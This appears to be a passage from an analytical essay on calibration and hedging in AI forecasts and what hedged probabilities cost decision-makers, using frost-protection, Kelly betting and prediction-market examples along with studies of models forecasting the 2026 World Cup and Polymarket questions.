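*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested hedged wording on three sets of factual questions with five open models. In the most successful version of the method, the model answers a question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree in meaning serves as its confidence. The researchers correct that confidence with Platt scaling, fitted on questions with known answers. They then look up phrases that express about the same confidence, and another model rewrites the answer using them.

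The gap between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right shrank by 45 to 59 percent when the correction was fitted on the same kind of question. An instruction to hedge when unsure was clearly less effective. Giving the rewriting model the corrected confidence without suggesting any phrases also produced worse calibration than the full method. Hedging words seem to work best when a measured confidence determines their strength.

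The rating method favours hedged answers, though. Three small language models judged how confident each answer sounded, under instructions to rate any short answer without hedges near 100 percent. Every such answer that turns out wrong therefore counts as a confident mistake, so a model that makes many errors will almost certainly improve its score by adding hedges. Yeh and colleagues found that these ratings agreed well with human judgments of the same phrases. But a forecast of "about 60 percent" already expresses its uncertainty, and adding hedging words could make it less clear.

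### Too sure about facts, too cautious about forecasts

Jhang cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which models' stated confidence in their answers was mostly between 80 and 100 percent. Bridgewater's researchers found that o3's forecasts were too close to 50 percent. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because confidence in an answer is different from the probability of an event. A forecast of 10 percent, for example, amounts to 90 percent confidence in "no".

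Even after this conversion, the same habit can produce opposite errors. Suppose a model is always 80 percent confident in its answer. If it is right 60 percent of the time on difficult factual questions and 55 percent of the time on share prices, it is overconfident by 20 and 25 points. If it is right 95 percent of the time when forecasting whether swimming records will survive the month, it is underconfident by 15 points. This can happen when a model's confidence varies less than its accuracy, even if the model is no more cautious about the future.

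A model's accuracy depends heavily on the information in its prompt. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right on 86 to 94 percent of questions when the articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, but on only 26 to 33 percent when they didn't. Although its questions were about future events, it was overconfident, as models often are on factual questions. Whether a question is open-ended or yes-or-no may therefore matter as much as whether it concerns the past or the future.

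Models could also have learned different tones from their training text, which tends to state facts flatly and hedge predictions. None of these studies tested that. A direct test would be to phrase both factual questions and forecasts as yes-or-no questions, give them to the same model, and estimate a correction coefficient for each kind.

Until someone does this, a correction from one kind of question shouldn't be applied to the other. Lowering GPT-4.1's average confidence of 98 percent to its accuracy of 72 percent takes a coefficient of about 0.24. Applying that coefficient to a 70 percent forecast from Bridgewater's system would give 55 percent. The coefficient that worked best for the system on its benchmark would instead give 87 percent.

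## What a hedged forecast costs a decision-maker

The harm a hedged forecast does depends on how someone uses it. Suppose a fruit grower can pay C to cover her trees and prevent a frost loss of L. If the chance of frost is p, leaving the trees uncovered costs her pL on average, so she should cover them when p is above C/L. Two forecasts on the same side of that threshold lead her to the same decision, however far apart they are.

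### Covering the trees

Let L be 100, and suppose that half of all nights have an 80 percent chance of frost and half have a 20 percent chance, as in the scoring example at the start. Covering the trees costs 70, so the threshold is 70 percent. If the forecaster says 80 and 20, the grower pays 70 to cover the trees on the likely nights and accepts an expected loss of 20 on the others, for an average cost of 45. If the forecaster says 60 and 40, she never covers them, and her average cost is 50. Although this second forecaster separates the two kinds of night perfectly, his forecasts save her nothing, because she would also average 50 if she knew only that frost comes on half the nights.

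If covering the trees costs 50, she covers them whether the forecast is 60 or 80 percent, and both forecasters bring her average cost down to 35. The table also includes other prices and the overconfident forecaster who says 95 and 5 percent.

| Cost of covering | No forecast | 80/20 | 60/40 | 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 30 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
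| 70 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 55 |

Hedging does damage only when the threshold lies between the stated and the true probability. Aldous and Bruss (2020) derive this in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* for the choice between an outdoor and an indoor wedding. When the perceived and true chances of rain are on opposite sides of the threshold, the loss is proportional to the distance between the true chance and the threshold. For the grower, the 60 percent forecast costs 10 on each likely night when covering costs 70, 19 when covering costs 61, and 1 when covering costs 79.

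The overconfident forecaster can leave her worse off than no forecast, as the first and last rows show. The hedging forecaster can't do that here, because his numbers move in the right direction from 50 percent, just not far enough. But this depends on the base rate being 50 percent. When an event is rare, hedging towards 50 percent moves the forecast away from what an uninformed person would assume. Halawi and colleagues' system gave Kevin McCarthy's resignation a 20 percent chance, while the crowd gave it 1 percent. Someone who could insure against a loss of 100 from the resignation for 10 would have bought the insurance based on the system's forecast. If the crowd was right, they would have paid 10 to avert an expected loss of 1.

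If someone faces many decisions whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the average cost per decision is L/2 times the Brier score, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the forecasts. The 60/40 forecaster's score is worse than the 80/20 forecaster's by 0.04, so with L = 100 his hedging costs 2 per decision on average. Aldous and Bruss find that the cost of a small error also grows with its square in several kinds of decision. A grower whose costs never change has a single threshold, so this average is of little use to her.

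### Betting at even odds

A bettor also has to decide how much to stake, so a hedged forecast can cost her money even when she backs the right side. Under the Kelly rule, she stakes the share of her funds that maximizes the expected growth of their logarithm. At even odds, that share is 2p − 1, where p is her chance of winning. If the true chance is 80 percent, she should stake 60 percent of her funds, for a growth rate of 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or 0.19 per bet. If she relies on a forecast of 60 percent instead, she stakes only 20 percent, and the growth rate falls to 0.10. Over ten bets of which she wins eight, her funds grow 2.8-fold instead of 6.9-fold.

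Overconfidence can do worse than slow the growth. The last column of the table is explained below.

| True chance | Stated chance | Kelly stake | Growth per bet | Growth at a quarter of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 98% | 96% | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 80% | 60% | −0.08 | 0.02 |

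In the last row, the bettor loses money in the long run even though her bet is favourable. If six of her ten bets win, she ends with 43 percent of what she started with.

Aldous and Bruss show that for chances near 50 percent, a bettor's funds grow at a rate of about 2(d² − e²), where d is her true edge over 50 percent and e is her error in estimating it. If the true chance is 55 percent, her funds don't grow if she forecasts 60 percent, and they shrink if she forecasts 65. Small errors in either direction reduce growth by about the same amount. But a bettor who underestimates her edge by its full size doesn't bet, so underestimating a real edge can't cost her more than the growth she would have had.

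Many bettors therefore stake less than the Kelly rule recommends. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probability is only an estimate. With stakes that small, the two losing bettors in the table no longer lose money, as the last column shows. But a hedged forecast already reduces the stake, and quartering it reduces it again. The bettor with a true chance of 80 percent and a stated chance of 60 percent stakes only 5 percent of her funds, and her growth rate drops to 0.03. A sensible stake therefore depends on which way the forecasts tend to be wrong, and someone who doesn't know that is probably safer staking too little.

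### When the market price is the threshold

Prediction markets rarely offer even odds. A contract that pays a dollar if an event happens might cost 75 cents, and it is worth buying only if the chance is above 75 percent. Suppose the true chance is 80 percent but the hedged forecast is 60 percent. A bettor who trusts the forecast will think the contract is overpriced and, instead of buying it, will buy the opposite one for 25 cents, although that one is worth only 20.

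Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, work out how accuracy and profit are related. In the simplest version of their rule, a bettor with forecast p facing a price q buys 2(p − q) contracts, or the opposite contracts if the number is negative. If the true chance is t and there are no trading costs, her expected profit is

2(p − q)(t − q) = [(q − t)² − (p − t)²] + (p − q)²

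The bracket is her advantage over the price in expected Brier score, and the last term is the squared distance between her forecast and the price. If her forecast is more accurate than the price, both terms are positive and she should make money. But she can also make money when her forecast is less accurate than the price. In one of their examples, a forecaster says 90 percent, the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60 percent. Buying the contract is profitable even though the price is closer to the truth. So a profitable record doesn't show that a model's probabilities are right.

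Under this rule, the bettor stakes more the further her forecast is from the market price. Forecasts pulled towards 50 percent differ most from prices near 0 and 100, so a bettor who uses them stakes the most where traders are surest. Suppose an event has a 98 percent chance of happening, the contract costs 95 cents, and the hedged forecast is 80 percent. The bettor buys the opposite contract for 5 cents, though its expected value is only 2 cents. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* measures a bet's edge by dividing the forecast by the price, so this bet looks good, with an edge of 4 (0.20 / 0.05).

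With three or more outcomes, a forecast more accurate than the market's can still lose money. Gu and colleagues give an example in which the market prices three outcomes at 80, 10 and 10 percent, the forecaster says 64, 32 and 4, and the true chances are 10, 10 and 80. The forecaster has the slightly better expected Brier score, but if she bets by the Kelly rule, she puts most of her money on the badly overpriced first outcome and loses 28 cents per dollar on average. They prove that only their own betting rule, apart from trivial variations, guarantees an expected profit whenever the forecast is more accurate than the market price, as long as trading costs are small. They also report that, of the strategies they tested on thousands of AI forecasts, only this one reliably turned accuracy into profit. One of the researchers works for Kalshi, which earns money from such trading.

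### When a user can undo the hedging

If a forecaster always says 60 percent when the chance is 80 and 40 when it is 20, the grower can read his 60s as 80s or lower her own threshold. Multiplying his log-odds by 3.4 would correct his forecasts, so she can divide the log-odds of her 70 percent threshold by 3.4, which gives a new threshold of 56 percent. She then covers her trees whenever he says 60, and her average cost falls to 45. Aldous and Bruss suggest that serious gamblers do something similar with their own records. A gambler who finds that only 15 percent of the events she rated at 20 percent happened can say 15 next time.

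A correction for hedging works only while the pattern of hedging stays the same. Extremizing, which moves forecasts away from 50 percent, helped Bridgewater's o3 system but made single forecasts by GPT-5.1 worse, so a user who switches models may need a new correction.

No correction helps when the forecaster gives different cases the same number. Suppose he forecasts a 60 percent chance of frost every night, but the chance is 80 percent on half the nights and 40 percent on the other half. His forecasts are calibrated, since frost occurs on 60 percent of nights overall. If frost on an uncovered crop costs the grower 100 and covering it costs 70, she never covers and pays 60 a night on average, while someone who could tell the nights apart would pay 55. If covering costs 50, she always covers and pays 50 instead of 45.

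Some chat models' forecasts of 50 percent may carry no information about the question. Halldórsson (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a pilot test with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Putting a full set of raw news articles into the prompt often exceeded the practical length limits, and the resulting forecasts resembled a coin flip. The thesis doesn't count these forecasts, but a user could not have corrected them with a formula. Shortening the input was the better remedy, and in the main study Halldórsson had the articles summarized first.

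Hedging matters less to someone who only needs a ranking. If the grower has enough covers for half her nights, she'll pick the nights with the highest forecasts, and these are the same nights whether the forecasts are 80 and 20 percent or 60 and 40. Uniform hedging keeps the order the same, but hedging more on some subjects than others can change it. If a model gives 60 percent to a political event with an 80 percent chance, and 70 percent to a football result with a 70 percent chance, it wrongly ranks the football result as more likely.

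Hedging towards 50 percent exaggerates unlikely disasters, so it can change how threats rank by expected loss even when their ranking by probability stays the same. Suppose one threat has an 80 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, and another has a 20 percent chance of causing a loss of 300. The expected losses are 80 and 60, so the first threat deserves attention first. If the forecasts are hedged to 60 and 40 percent, the expected losses become 60 and 120, and the second threat moves to the top.

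### Four models and a bookmaker at the 2026 World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok on all 104 matches. About a day before each match, every model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw, and could bet up to 100 virtual dollars. The researchers settled the bets at published odds, based on the result after 90 minutes.

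The models were almost as accurate as the bookmaker. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.471 to 0.483, compared with 0.469 for the odds and 0.667 for an even split among the three results. Ding and colleagues conclude that no model beat the market, but in their breakdown by stage, Gemini was slightly ahead of the market in the group matches and the other three models were ahead in the knockout rounds. The differences are so small that the models and the market effectively tied.

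All four models were underconfident about the result they considered most likely. The published accuracy and calibration figures imply that they gave that result an average chance of 55 to 59 percent, but it happened in 65 to 68 percent of matches. The bookmaker's odds also underrated all but the heavy favourites. Favourites priced near 48 percent won 62 percent of the time, and those priced near 62 percent won 78 percent, while those priced around 81 percent won about as often as the odds implied. The models' underconfidence may therefore reflect a good tournament for favourites rather than hedging. Chance can easily shift a win rate over 104 matches by 5 points, and the four models chose the same likeliest result in 92 percent of matches, so their results are not independent evidence.

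The betting results differed far more than the forecasts.

| Bettor | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return | Bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 5% |
| $100 on every favourite | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% | 0% |

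Claude mentioned the market in every forecast but still bet against the favourite more often than not. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident. A hedged forecast would produce this behaviour. If the odds imply a 62 percent chance for the favourite and the model's forecast is 55 percent, the favourite looks overpriced and the draw or the underdog looks underpriced. Ding and colleagues don't test this explanation, and a preference for long odds would produce much the same bets. Comparing each bet with the model's stated probability would help distinguish the two explanations, and the data are public.

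Claude's cautious betting, however, limited its losses. Its average bet was 21 dollars, compared with Gemini's 84, so it lost only 275 dollars despite having by far the worst return.

The researchers say that the more a model bet against the market, the worse it did. That is true of profit in dollars, which depends on how much each model staked, but ChatGPT earned a better return on its stakes than Gemini while betting against the favourite more than twice as often. Grok's five bets against the favourite also made money. Betting on every favourite succeeded partly through luck. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5 percent, so if favourites had won only as often as the odds implied, the same bets would have lost roughly 500 dollars.

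### Simulated trades on Polymarket

In the main part of his study, Halldórsson compared forecasts from six older or cheaper models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to DeepSeek R1, with Polymarket prices on 53 markets. He collected the forecasts in the summer of 2025, before the markets resolved. The market prices were more accurate than every model's forecasts. Averaging the models' forecasts, with or without the market price, wasn't more accurate than using the price alone.

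He then fitted a regression that combined the price with the models' forecasts. At three points in each market's life, a simulated trader bought one "yes" contract if the combined probability was above the price and one "no" contract if it was below. When he fitted and tested the regression on the same markets, the trader made $15.58 over 159 trades. When he left each market out of the fit before trading on it, the profit fell to $1.10, less than a cent per trade. Buying whichever side the market favoured earned almost four times as much.

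This result is some evidence against hedging as the main problem with these models. A regression can correct forecasts that are consistently too close to 50 percent by moving them further away, so if hedging had been hiding useful information, the combination should have recovered some of it. It may have failed because the models had little information that traders lacked. But 53 markets are also too few to estimate reliable weights for seven closely related forecasts, and the thesis reports that the estimated weights were unstable. The simulation left out trading fees, so the profit of $1.10 is probably too high.

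### Mixing a forecast with the market price

Combining the forecasts of Bridgewater's system with market prices improved on the prices alone, even though the system had a worse Brier score than the market on the 1,610 prediction-market questions (0.126 against 0.111, where lower is better). Alur and colleagues fitted the weighted average of the two that had the lowest Brier score, with a weight of 0.33 on the system and 0.67 on the market. This average scored 0.106 on questions left out of the fit.

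Combining a better forecaster's predictions with a worse one's can improve them if the two make different mistakes. Judging by the published scores, the system and the market were typically about 20 percentage points apart, and some of that disagreement must have been useful. The 95 percent interval for the system's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, which supports giving it some weight but leaves the amount uncertain. The questions came from only 322 markets in politics, economics and technology, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

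Mixing the system's forecast with the market price didn't help on a smaller set of 76 market questions from ForecastBench. The system alone scored 0.075, the market price 0.097 and the mixture 0.079, so a user would have done slightly better to ignore the market. But the set is small, and the interval for the system's weight in the mixture, from 0.42 to 1.00, is too wide to conclude that the market price added nothing.

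Lowering the Brier score from 0.111 to 0.106 saves about 0.25 per decision when the possible loss is 100 and the decision-maker's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. A firm that makes thousands of such decisions might find that worth paying for. The grower with one orchard would gain only on nights when the mixture and the market price fell on opposite sides of her threshold.
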